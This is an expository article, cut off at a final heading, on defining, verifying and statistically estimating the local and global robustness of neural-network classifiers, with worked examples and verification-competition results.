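# Local and global robustness of deep learning models: estimating each and combining the estimates

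## What do local and global robustness mean?

In machine learning, robustness is the stability of a model's output when its input changes slightly. Deep learning models, which compute their output through many layers of simple numerical units, often lack it. For example, a change too small for a person to notice can make a model mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. Local robustness is stability around one input, such as a photograph of a stop sign and all the slightly noisy versions of it. Global robustness is stability over all the inputs the model may receive. Anyone deciding whether to use a model in a car or an aircraft wants to know its global robustness, but most methods examine one input at a time, and a result for one input may not hold for another.

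Both terms have more than one definition, and the same model can pass under one and fail under another.

### Inputs, scores and distances

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. Given an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, it computes a numerical score for each label and returns the label with the highest score, written f(x). (Some papers call these scores "confidences", but they are unrelated to the statistical confidence levels discussed at the end of this section.) The decision boundary separates regions of inputs with different labels and consists of points where two scores tie for the highest.

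A perturbation is a change to an input, such as sensor noise or an attacker's deliberate edit. Its size is the distance between the original input and the changed one. A common choice of distance for images is the largest change to any single pixel, so two images are within 0.01 of each other if no pixel differs by more than 0.01. All the points within a distance ε of an input x form the norm ball of radius ε around x. Other distances, such as ordinary straight-line distance, give balls of a different shape and can lead to a different conclusion about whether a model is robust.

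The input domain is the set of all inputs the model can receive. For an image classifier, this includes every possible arrangement of pixel values, nearly all of which look like static. The input distribution describes how often each input occurs. For example, street scenes are common, while static almost never appears. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile when it describes the inputs a system receives in actual use.

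### Robustness at one input

The usual definition of local robustness is worst-case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network locally robust at x if every point within a chosen radius of x gets the same label as x. A single point with a different label, called an adversarial example, breaks the property. The answer is yes or no, and it depends on the radius. Katz and colleagues note that a sensible radius differs between inputs, because a point deep inside the region of one label should tolerate large changes, while a point near a boundary may reasonably tolerate almost none. An alternative to choosing a radius is to find the safe radius, the largest radius around x within which no adversarial example exists.

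A yes or no leaves out how common the adversarial examples are. A ball in which one point in a billion gets another label fails the test, and so does a ball in which half of them do. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, therefore asked for a probability. Pick a rule for perturbing x at random, for instance uniformly over the ball, and call the result x′. The local failure probability is

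p(x) = probability that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

They argue that a network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly not be perfectly robust and that most applications accept some risk, so the practical question is whether p(x) lies below a threshold. If the network's scores vary continuously and the perturbations can land anywhere in the ball, p(x) = 0 is equivalent to worst-case robustness, apart from exact ties between scores. When p(x) is above zero, the two notions differ, because p(x) distinguishes between degrees of failure.

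Worst-case robustness needs only a ball, while p(x) also needs a distribution of perturbations inside it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that this distribution is rarely known in practice. Most experiments use uniform or bell-shaped noise in its place. Which notion fits depends on the threat. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, ties worst-case robustness to security, where an attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the model fail, and probabilistic robustness to reliability, where there is no attacker.

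### Robustness of the whole model

One way to make the worst-case definition global is to demand it everywhere at once: any two inputs in the domain that lie within ε of each other must get the same label. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the difference in terms of what varies. In the local property the centre is fixed and only the perturbed input is free; in the global one both inputs are free, so the property concerns two runs of the network. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) gives the definition in this strict form and calls it "almost impossible" to satisfy, because most networks have adversarial examples. (The trouble goes deeper: every useful classifier has a boundary somewhere, with close pairs on either side of it.)

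Katz and colleagues used a less strict version, which requires the scores of two close inputs to differ by less than a set tolerance. The label may still change at a boundary if the scores stay within that tolerance. This version also suits models that output a quantity instead of a label. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of an adaptive cruise control, which should not react very differently to two similar traffic situations.

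A statement about every pair of inputs does not reflect how often those inputs occur, so the remaining two definitions use the input distribution. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, observed that only a classifier with the same output everywhere has a safe radius of at least some fixed size at every input. They instead measured the fraction of inputs, drawn from the distribution, at which the safe radius is large enough. This fraction is the robust share, q. A softer version counts an input as robust if its p(x) is at most some tolerance κ, such as one in a thousand.

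The other option is to average p(x) over the input distribution, which gives the overall failure probability λ. Equivalently, λ is the probability that the label changes when a randomly drawn input is randomly perturbed. Zhao instead uses 1 − λ, the probability that the label stays the same, and calls it total statistical robustness.

The share of inputs on which a model is worst-case robust and its average probability of failure, λ, can rank two models in opposite orders. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) describes a network that reads medical scans from different hospitals, each with its own random noise. Suppose that training makes the network worst-case robust on 80% of scans but that noise often fools it on the other 20%. If noise fools it half the time on those scans, λ is 10%. A network that withstands 95% of random perturbations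 overall has a λ of 5% and would misdiagnose fewer patients, even if it is worst-case robust on far fewer scans.

### One classifier, three answers

A very small example shows how far apart the definitions lie. Take inputs that are single numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The classifier returns label A below 0.5 and label B from 0.5 upwards. The radius ε is 0.01, and a random perturbation moves the input to a point chosen uniformly within 0.01 of it. (Near 0 and 1 the perturbation can leave the interval. That changes nothing here, since no label changes near the ends.)

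The statement about every pair is false, because the inputs 0.499 and 0.501 lie 0.002 apart and get different labels. It remains false at any smaller radius, because there is always a closer pair around 0.5 with different labels.

The ball around x crosses the boundary only if x lies within 0.01 of 0.5. The interval from 0.49 to 0.51 has length 0.02 and holds 2% of the inputs. The other 98% are locally robust, so the robust share q is 98%.

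*The overall failure probability.* For the 98%, p(x) = 0. Now take an input at a distance d from 0.5, with d less than 0.01. Its perturbed version falls uniformly on a stretch of length 0.02, and the part of that stretch beyond the boundary has length 0.01 − d. Hence

p(x) = (0.01 − d) / 0.02.

This is one half at the boundary and falls linearly to zero at d = 0.01, so it averages one quarter over the vulnerable 2%. The overall average is λ = 0.02 × 1/4 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which means 99.5% of randomly perturbed inputs keep their label.

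For any small radius ε, the same steps give q = 1 − 2ε and λ = ε/2. Halving the radius to 0.005 raises q to 99% and the proportion of unchanged labels to 99.75%, but the statement about every pair is still false. At the original radius of 0.01, a tolerance of κ = 10% raises q from 98% to 98.4%, because inputs at least 0.008 from the boundary then count as robust.

The average share of unchanged labels, 1 − λ (99.5% here), can never be smaller than the worst-case share (98%), because each locally robust input contributes 1 to the average and every other input contributes something between 0 and 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove this ordering in general and also show what happens as the perturbations become more adversarial. In the example, noise that always adds exactly 0.01 would flip the inputs from 0.49 up to 0.5, and 99% would keep their label. Noise that always pushes inputs 0.01 towards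 the boundary would flip inputs on both sides, and only the worst-case share of 98% would keep their label. The 99.5% figure therefore depends on the uniform noise as well as the classifier.

The classifier that fails the test on labels can pass the test on scores. Suppose the score for B is x and the score for A is 1 − x, which produces exactly the labels above. If two inputs are within 0.01 of each other, their scores for each class are too, so the condition of Katz and colleagues holds for any tolerance above 0.01.

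### Which label the perturbed input has to match

So far, we have compared the perturbed input's label with a reference label, the model's own output at the centre. The reference label could instead be the centre's true label, and the choice matters more than it seems to.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything to show why robustness alone cannot support a claim of reliability. The classifier is useless, but its robustness measured against its own output is perfect. No perturbation changes its label, so every pair agrees, q is 100% and λ is zero. Similarly, on the interval, a classifier that always answers A would be perfectly robust but wrong on half of the inputs if B is the correct label from 0.5 upwards.

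Comparing the model's output with the true label removes this loophole. Wang, Webb and Rainforth do this in their network-wide measure, so it is a failure rate that includes ordinary mistakes, unlike the λ defined above. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri do something similar with the share. They call a classifier astute at an input if it is both robust and correct there.

The two reference labels can give very different numbers even for a sensible model. If the classifier on the interval still changes its label at 0.5 but the correct label changes at 0.6, the model is wrong on 10% of inputs. λ is still 0.5% when measured against the model's own output, but the failure rate against the true label is 10%. Perturbations hardly affect the second figure because they turn right answers into wrong ones just below 0.5 as often as they turn wrong answers into right ones just above it. When the model is correct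 at the centre, the two reference labels are the same, so the figures agree.

A perturbation may also change the correct answer. If the correct label on the interval changes at 0.5, the original classifier never makes a mistake, but λ is 0.5% under either reference label because the perturbed input sometimes belongs to the other class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) that a perfectly correct classifier can be rated badly non-robust for this reason. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the ball covers the whole input space and the reference is the true label at the centre. The best possible classifier then has a constant output.

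Diochnos and colleagues prefer to compare the label the model gives a perturbed input with that input's own true label. This is in principle the right comparison for counting mistakes, but as Wang, Webb and Rainforth remark, nobody has true labels for the perturbed points, so most work uses the true label of the centre instead. This substitution is probably harmless for images at the usual radii. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that in real image datasets, images of different classes lie much further apart than the radii used in robustness studies. The substitution is less safe for other kinds of data.

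Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, finds that the literature often mixes up these definitions, and that some results appear to contradict each other only because they use different ones.

### Where the terms come from

The terms "local robustness" and "global robustness", as used here, come from attempts to prove properties of neural networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented *Reluplex*, a program that could prove or refute statements about networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The *Reluplex* paper separates local robustness, "measured for a specific" input, from global robustness, which applies to all inputs at once. The program could handle local robustness for networks of several hundred units, but global robustness for only a few dozen. Statistical work began with p(x), which Webb and colleagues presented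 at a conference in 2019. Wang, Webb and Rainforth extended it from single inputs to the whole distribution that same year.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that there was no consensus on what counts as robustness to attacks, and "global robustness" has since gained more meanings. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, mention work that uses the term for the average safe radius over a test set. This is a distance, not a probability, and would be 0.25 for the classifier on the interval. Their own measure covers one label at a time. For "airplane", it is the probability that a small perturbation of an airplane image changes the "airplane" score by less than a set amount. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) again uses a property of every pair, but applies it only to classifications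 with a high score. It also defines a weaker variant that allows the label to change if the new label has a low score, on the reasoning that a person could check such cases by hand. A claim that a model is "globally robust" means little unless the reader knows which quantity was computed, against which reference label and over which inputs.

### What a confidence level adds

We can calculate λ exactly on the interval, but not for a real network. The usual approach is to estimate it by drawing sample inputs, perturbing them, and counting how many change their label. The count varies from one run to the next, so a careful statement gives both a bound on λ and a confidence level, as in "λ is at most 1%, with 95% confidence".

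To justify such a statement, we can draw 299 inputs independently from the input distribution and perturb each once. If no label changes, we state that λ is at most 1%; otherwise we state nothing. If λ is actually larger than 1%, each draw keeps its label with probability below 0.99, so all 299 do so with probability below 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. Whatever the model, we would therefore make a false statement in fewer than 5% of runs. The 95% describes how often the procedure would be right if we repeated the sampling.

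λ is a property of the model and its inputs, while the confidence level describes the method of measuring. Drawing 459 inputs instead of 299 raises the confidence in the same bound to 99% but does not change λ. A confidence level of 95% does not mean that 95% of inputs are robust. It also does not mean that λ has a 95% chance of lying below 1%, because λ is a fixed number. A run can also fail to produce the bound even when the bound is true. With the λ of 0.5% from the example, all 299 labels stay the same in only about 22% of runs.

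The same separation applies at a single input. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), which deals with classifiers whose inputs have noise added to protect privacy, uses one number for the share of perturbations that may change the label and another for the chance that the test result is wrong. The samples must also come from the distribution the claim is about. Otherwise, the bound is on the wrong λ, whatever the confidence level. By contrast, a proof that a ball contains no adversarial example has no confidence level because it does not rely on sampling.

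## How is worst-case robustness at a single input established?

Two kinds of program can test robustness at a single input: attacks, which can only disprove it, and verifiers, which can prove it. An attack searches the norm ball around the input for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the example. If it finds none, one may still exist. A verifier tries to prove that none exists, but a failed attempt may only mean that the method was too imprecise. Many verifiers also search for adversarial examples, so they can disprove robustness too. De Palma and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, define a verifier as a function with three possible outputs: 1 for a proof, −1 for an adversarial example and 0 for no answer.

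### Searching for an adversarial example

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the ball, computes which small change would most reduce the current label's lead over the others, and takes a step in that direction. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back inside. After a set number of steps, it restarts from another point.

How much evidence of robustness a failed attack provides depends on the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, a tool that runs a PGD attack and then makes a quick attempt at a proof. On 200 problems with small photographs (the CIFAR-100 dataset), SuperSimple found adversarial examples in 33 cases, and no other tool found more. On SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems whose designers hid adversarial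 examples from PGD, it found none, while the winning tool found 45. Ordinary training probably does not hide adversarial examples this well, but a tester cannot tell from a failed attack whether the network hides them.

### A proof on a network with two units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. The units receive

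a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂.

The score of label A is always 2.5, and the score of label B is ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). At the input (0, 0), B scores 0, so the label is A. We want to know whether the label stays A within radius 1, that is, for all x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. A lower bound on the margin, the score of A minus the score of B, proves that it does if the bound is above zero over this whole region.

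We first bound each layer in turn. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and B scores at most 4. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which doesn't prove the model is robust here. The bound is loose because it allows for both units outputting 2 at once, which can't happen, since a = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and b = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

A better bound accounts for how the units depend on the inputs. Both units are unstable, meaning that their input can be positive or negative within the ball. This makes them harder to bound because the graph of ReLU has a kink at zero. We can relax them by bounding each ReLU from above with a straight line. When a and b are between −2 and 2, ReLU(a) is at most a/2 + 1 and ReLU(b) is at most b/2 + 1. Adding these bounds shows that B's score is at most (a + b)/2 + 2. Since a + b = 2x₁, this equals x₁ + 2, which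 is at most 3. The margin is now at least −0.5, which is closer to zero than the previous bound but still doesn't prove robustness.

We split into cases by the sign of a. If a ≤ 0, the unit for a outputs zero, so B scores at most 2 and the margin is at least 0.5. If a ≥ 0, the unit outputs a, and keeping the line for b bounds B's score by 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This bound can reach 3, so we split this case again by the sign of b. If b ≥ 0, B scores a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If b ≤ 0, B scores a, which is also at most 2. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 in every case, and the network is robust at (0, 0) for radius 1.

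This procedure of bounding, splitting the unresolved cases and bounding again is called branch and bound. Methods that stop earlier can prove robustness only within a smaller radius.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 1 | Proves robustness at radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding each layer | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Straight-line relaxation | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | 1.25 |

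At radius 1.5, branch and bound disproves the property instead. Where a and b are both positive, the score for B is 2x₁, which reaches 3 at the point (1.5, 0), so that point gets label B. An attack could easily miss this, because only about 9% of the ball gets label B. Ten random points would all miss that part almost 40% of the time. PGD can also fail if it starts in the quarter of the ball where a and b are both negative. Both units output zero there, so small steps do not change the scores and PGD has no direction to follow.

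### Why a complete answer can take so long

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or an adversarial example. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear once we fix the sign of every unstable unit. But each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so twenty units can produce more than a million. Good bounds can settle most cases early, as they did above for a ≤ 0, but this isn't guaranteed.

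This difficulty extends beyond branch and bound. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so a verifier that was always fast could also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. One VNN-COMP benchmark illustrates this link with networks that encode logical formulas. For each network, an input with the forbidden output exists exactly when the formula can be made true. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 of these problems, some with as many as 100 logical variables, so worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify.

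In practice every tool has a time limit. De Palma and Urban point out that this makes complete verifiers incomplete too.

Incomplete verifiers stop at the relaxation or split only a little, so they can fail to verify many robust inputs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, checked 88 handwritten digits that a small network labelled correctly. Complete verification proved 69 of them robust, while an incomplete method proved only 56, missing 13 robust digits.

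### What verifiers could do in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP runs all tools on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with straight-line relaxations, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and runs on graphics processors.

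α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck came close behind with 2,278.6, well ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. Its two developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. This is not a success rate for typical inputs, because some of the problems do not concern local robustness and the people who propose benchmarks often remove the easy cases. The CIFAR-100 problems, for example, exclude images that a basic relaxation can prove robust. Of these 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 127, found adversarial examples for 33 and left 40 undecided after 100 seconds each. It also proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow only one pixel to change.

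The competition also shows that a proof, although it has no confidence level, is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner that were wrong or lacked a valid adversarial example. A false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds an adversarial example in the same ball. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. In the long term, the organisers aim to require tools to output their proofs.

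### Cheaper proofs for many inputs

One valid proof is enough to establish robustness at an input, so it makes sense to try a fast verifier first. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) runs incomplete verifiers from fastest to slowest and passes on only the inputs that remain unproved. In its example with handwritten digits, the slow verifier alone took 156 minutes and proved 22% of the inputs robust. Adding a fast verifier before it cut the time to 72 minutes and raised the share proved to 36%. The extra proofs are surprising because the slow verifier has tighter bounds, but its solver sometimes failed to converge on inputs that the fast one could handle. At most 48% of the inputs could have been robust, so the cascade left up to 12% robust but unproved.

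Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen save time differently, by proving several balls at once. Their system, BaVerLy, groups images with the same label that activate nearly the same ReLU units. The grouping matters because if a unit is active for one image and inactive for another, merging their balls makes it unstable, and every unstable unit adds cases. BaVerLy works through each group as follows:

1. It bounds every ball separately through the early layers.
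2. It gives a solver one joint problem covering the remaining layers for the whole group. If the solver finds no violation, all the balls are robust.
3. If there is a violation, a variable in the problem identifies the ball it came from. BaVerLy checks that ball alone with a complete method, since the violation may be an artefact of the bounds, and carries on with the others.

During the run it also learns which group size proves the most balls per unit of time.

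Merging the balls at the input works badly. A variant that enclosed them in a single box and never rechecked a ball alone proved at most two balls robust in ten hours, on a set where BaVerLy settled all 98 in under an hour and a half. BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as running MIPVerify, the complete verifier it builds on, one ball at a time. The largest speedup was 4.1 times, which cut 24 hours to 6. These networks had between 500 and 7,144 ReLU units, and MIPVerify was not among the 2026 competitors, so it is unclear how much the leading tools would gain from the same approach.

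### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for these methods, randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee without looking inside the network. It replaces f with a smoothed classifier g, and the guarantee applies to g rather than f. To classify an input, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times and returns the label that f gives most often.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and f gives label A to a share P of all noisy copies of x, with P above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then returns A at every point within a straight-line distance

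R = σ · Φ⁻¹(P)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(P) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share P of a bell curve lies, for example 1.28 for 90%. The reason is that moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and there is a limit to how much of its share A can lose. The loss is greatest when A's region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then A keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z, and this stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The classifier on the interval in the previous section has just such a boundary. If we let the noise run past the ends of the interval, R is exactly the distance from x to the boundary.

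P has to be estimated by sampling, which is why the result carries a confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies all get label A, we can state with 99.9% confidence that P is at least 99.3%. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then about 1.23. Ten times as many copies, again all labelled A, would raise it only to about 1.60. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by only about 0.022 covers a distance of 1.23.

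The same count also estimates the local failure probability. If f(x) is A and the perturbations are this noise, then P = 1 − p(x). A p(x) of 1% does not rule out an adversarial example right next to x. The smoothing certificate rules out every adversarial example within R, but only for g. f may still have some there, so anyone who wants to rely on the certificate has to deploy g and run f many times on each input. Even then, g's answer comes from a finite number of noisy copies and will occasionally be wrong.

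### When the correct label changes inside the ball

All these methods check whether the label stays the same, even where a perturbation changes the correct answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined whether the network's new labels were mistakes in adversarial examples found by α,β-CROWN. In one case the original image was a 0 that also looked like a 6, and the network labelled the perturbed version a 6, which a person could accept.

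Afzal and colleagues checked the results for one digit network by hand and found that the new label was acceptable in 79 of 695 adversarial examples, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts.) For a network that classifies photographs, it was acceptable in 35 of 615, or 5.7%. They also tried to automate the judgement by polling other networks, but this worked badly on the digits. The poll marked 48 cases as acceptable, 13 of which were real mistakes, and missed 44 that were acceptable.

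The same images imply that the opposite error is possible, although Afzal and colleagues did not count such cases. If the network had answered 0 throughout that first ball, a verifier could have proved it robust there, even though the ball contains images that look like a 6. The proof would be mathematically correct, but it would not show that the label should stay constant. Dong and colleagues' evidence that images of different classes lie far apart does not remove this problem, because an ambiguous digit can be far from every other image in the dataset and still need only a small change to look like a different digit.

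### Proved, broken, undecided

Running a verifier on a whole test set sorts the inputs into three groups: those proven robust, those with a counterexample, and those left undecided. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network and left 5% undecided overall.

Two of these networks classify small photographs, and the perturbation radius for both is 2 brightness levels out of 255. For the standard network, the verifier proved 66.0% of the images robust and correctly labelled, and left 6.6% undecided. For a wider version, it proved 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided. The wider network's remaining 25.4% are broken when the true label is the reference, including the 14.6% that it mislabels without any perturbation.

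Either network could be the more robust one on these images. The standard network's true robust share is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. Counting only proofs would rank the standard network higher. A later section shows how to turn such counts into an interval for the robust share q.

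## How is the probability of failure around a single input estimated?

The local failure probability, p(x), is the chance that a random perturbation of the input x changes the label. We still don't know this probability when a verifier finds an adversarial example or runs out of time. We can estimate it for a network of any size by sampling, which only requires running the network.

### Counting failures

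The simplest method is to draw n perturbations of the input x independently from a chosen distribution, count the number k for which the model's label differs from its label for x, and divide k by n. If k is zero, the estimate is also zero, but p(x) may be positive but too small for a failure to appear in n draws.

The Clopper–Pearson bound turns the count into a statement with a confidence level. For 95% confidence, it is the value of p(x) at which k or fewer failures would occur with a probability of exactly 5%. If no draw fails, the reasoning is the same as in the 299-draw example for λ, and the bound is the solution of

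(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For n = 2,995 the solution is just below 0.001, so 2,995 draws without a failure give 95% confidence that p(x) is below 0.001. One failure among them would raise the bound to about 0.0016. Showing with confidence ψ that at least a share R of perturbations keep their label takes ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R) failure-free draws, rounded up. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same formula to estimate the range of values that a unit inside a network can take.

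When there are failures, software computes the bound from the Beta distribution. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies randomised smoothing to image fingerprints, gives the formula. It uses one set of noisy copies to choose the most common label and a fresh set to compute the bound, because reusing the first set would bias the estimate in favour of the chosen label.

The bound requires no assumptions about the network, because each draw either fails or doesn't and the draws are independent, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. But we have to fix n in advance, because someone who keeps drawing until the bound looks good enough will state false bounds more than 5% of the time.

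Hoeffding's inequality is a more general alternative. It applies to the average of any independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, not just to yes-or-no outcomes. With 95% confidence,

p(x) ≤ k/n + √(ln 20 / 2n).

This generality helps when averaging values such as p(x) over many inputs, but it makes the bound much looser when failures are rare.

| Result of sampling | Clopper–Pearson bound (95%) | Hoeffding bound (95%) |
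|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 299 draws | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 0 failures in 2,995 draws | 0.10% | 2.2% |
| 10 failures in 10,000 draws | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| 0 failures in 1,000,000 draws | 0.0003% | 0.12% |

To bring the Hoeffding bound down to 0.1%, we would need about 1.5 million draws without a failure, 500 times as many as with Clopper–Pearson.

Even the tighter bound needs about 3/p draws to show that p(x) is below p, which is three million draws for one in a million and three billion for one in a billion. Measuring p(x) takes even more draws than bounding it. The typical error of k/n, relative to p(x), is about 1/√(n·p(x)), so an accuracy of 10% takes about 100/p(x) draws. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a p(x) of 10⁻⁵, which requires ten million draws.

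### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reduced this cost with a method from rare-event statistics, adaptive multilevel splitting. It breaks one very small probability into a product of moderate ones. The method relies on the margin between the reference label and the highest-scoring other label. A perturbation fails when its margin drops to zero, and a small positive margin means that it nearly failed. The steps are as follows:

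1. Draw N perturbations and compute the margin of each.
2. Keep the tenth with the smallest margins and discard the rest. The largest margin among the survivors becomes the threshold.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N samples again. Move each copy many times by small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or takes the margin above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new samples, so that the threshold falls each time. Stop when at least a tenth of the samples fail.
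5. Multiply together one tenth for every threshold passed and the share of failures in the last set.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows the arithmetic. At the input (0, 0) it is robust within any radius below 1.25. At radius 1.25001 it has adversarial examples, but only in a very thin strip, and for uniform perturbations p(x) is 4 in a million. A plain sample of 2,995 draws would miss the strip almost 99% of the time. Splitting approaches it in stages. A tenth of the ball has a margin below 0.458, a tenth of that part has a margin below 0.0495, and the next three thresholds are about 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00003. Below the last threshold, 40% of the points fail. The estimate is therefore

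0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.000004.

An actual run would give slightly different thresholds and final share. With N = 10,000 and fully independent samples at each stage, the typical error would be about 7% of the estimate.

Whether splitting saves work depends on the number of moves in step 3. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per copy, which would take up to 50 million network runs for the five rounds of moves here. Plain sampling would need about as many runs for the same accuracy. Splitting saves work when failures are rarer. For a p(x) of 10⁻¹², it needs roughly 110 million runs, compared with about 100 trillion for plain sampling.

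Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. A complete verifier had already shown that 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations.

### What a splitting estimate supports

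A failing perturbation proves that the network is not robust at the input, but the estimated probability of failure is less certain. The estimate is correct on average if the samples at each stage are independent draws from the region below the threshold. However, a copied sample that has moved only a little still resembles its original, so the samples can cluster in one part of the region and miss failures elsewhere. Repeating the run shows how much the estimate varies, but every run may share the same bias. The estimate therefore has an error bar but no guaranteed confidence level, unlike a Clopper–Pearson interval.

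When p(x) is zero, the threshold never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero, so splitting can't distinguish a robust ball from one in which failures are rarer than the minimum.

*SCARCE* proves that, for a version of splitting, the estimate is unlikely to be far above the true probability, even if the tester stops early. At 95% confidence, the estimate is less than 20 times the true probability, so an estimate of 4 in a million would mean that p(x) is more than 0.2 in a million. This guarantee doesn't provide the upper limit on p(x) that a safety claim needs.

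The choice of score also affects how accurate the estimate is. *SCARCE* replaces a hand-designed score with a measure of how close a sample lies to known failures, as represented by a second, trained network. On handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than traditional splitting's. However, it needs labelled failures to start with, so it suits cases where failures are rare but someone has already collected some.

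### The last-particle test

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) changes the procedure to support a confidence statement. The tester chooses a critical probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰, and an acceptable chance of wrongly passing the network, such as 1%. The method keeps a small set of samples, often only two. At each step it replaces the sample with the largest margin with a new one whose margin is smaller. If all the samples fail, the test stops and the network doesn't pass. If some still haven't failed after a fixed number of steps, the tester concludes that p(x) is below the critical probability.

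If every replacement is an independent draw from the region below the current margin, the number of replacements made before all N samples fail follows exactly a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p(x)). With two samples and p(x) equal to a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the mean is 46. The probability of needing 64 or more steps is then below 1%, so the network passes if the samples have not all failed after 64 steps. At about 40 network runs per step, this takes roughly 2,600 runs, while the equivalent plain test would need 46 billion draws without a failure. Lowering the critical probability to 10⁻³⁰ raises the number of steps only to 167.

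The 99% confidence depends on the replacements being independent. The program only approximates this, by copying a surviving sample and moving it a few dozen times. Tit and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially as the number of moves grows, but a tester can't use the proof to determine whether 40 moves are enough for a particular network.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with a complete verifier on 225 problems from aircraft collision avoidance, using a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe, but it also passed nine that the verifier did not. They count these nine as false passes and attribute them to a critical probability that was still too high. The test would also have passed these cases if its samples had never reached the failures, and the agreement between ten repeated runs does not rule this out.

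The test is fast enough for large image classifiers. For ResNet50, a standard network for photographs, it needed about 1,500 runs and 34 seconds per image at a radius of 0.02, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the test passed 81 of 100 correctly labelled images at that radius and 59 at a radius of 0.06.

### Following the gradient

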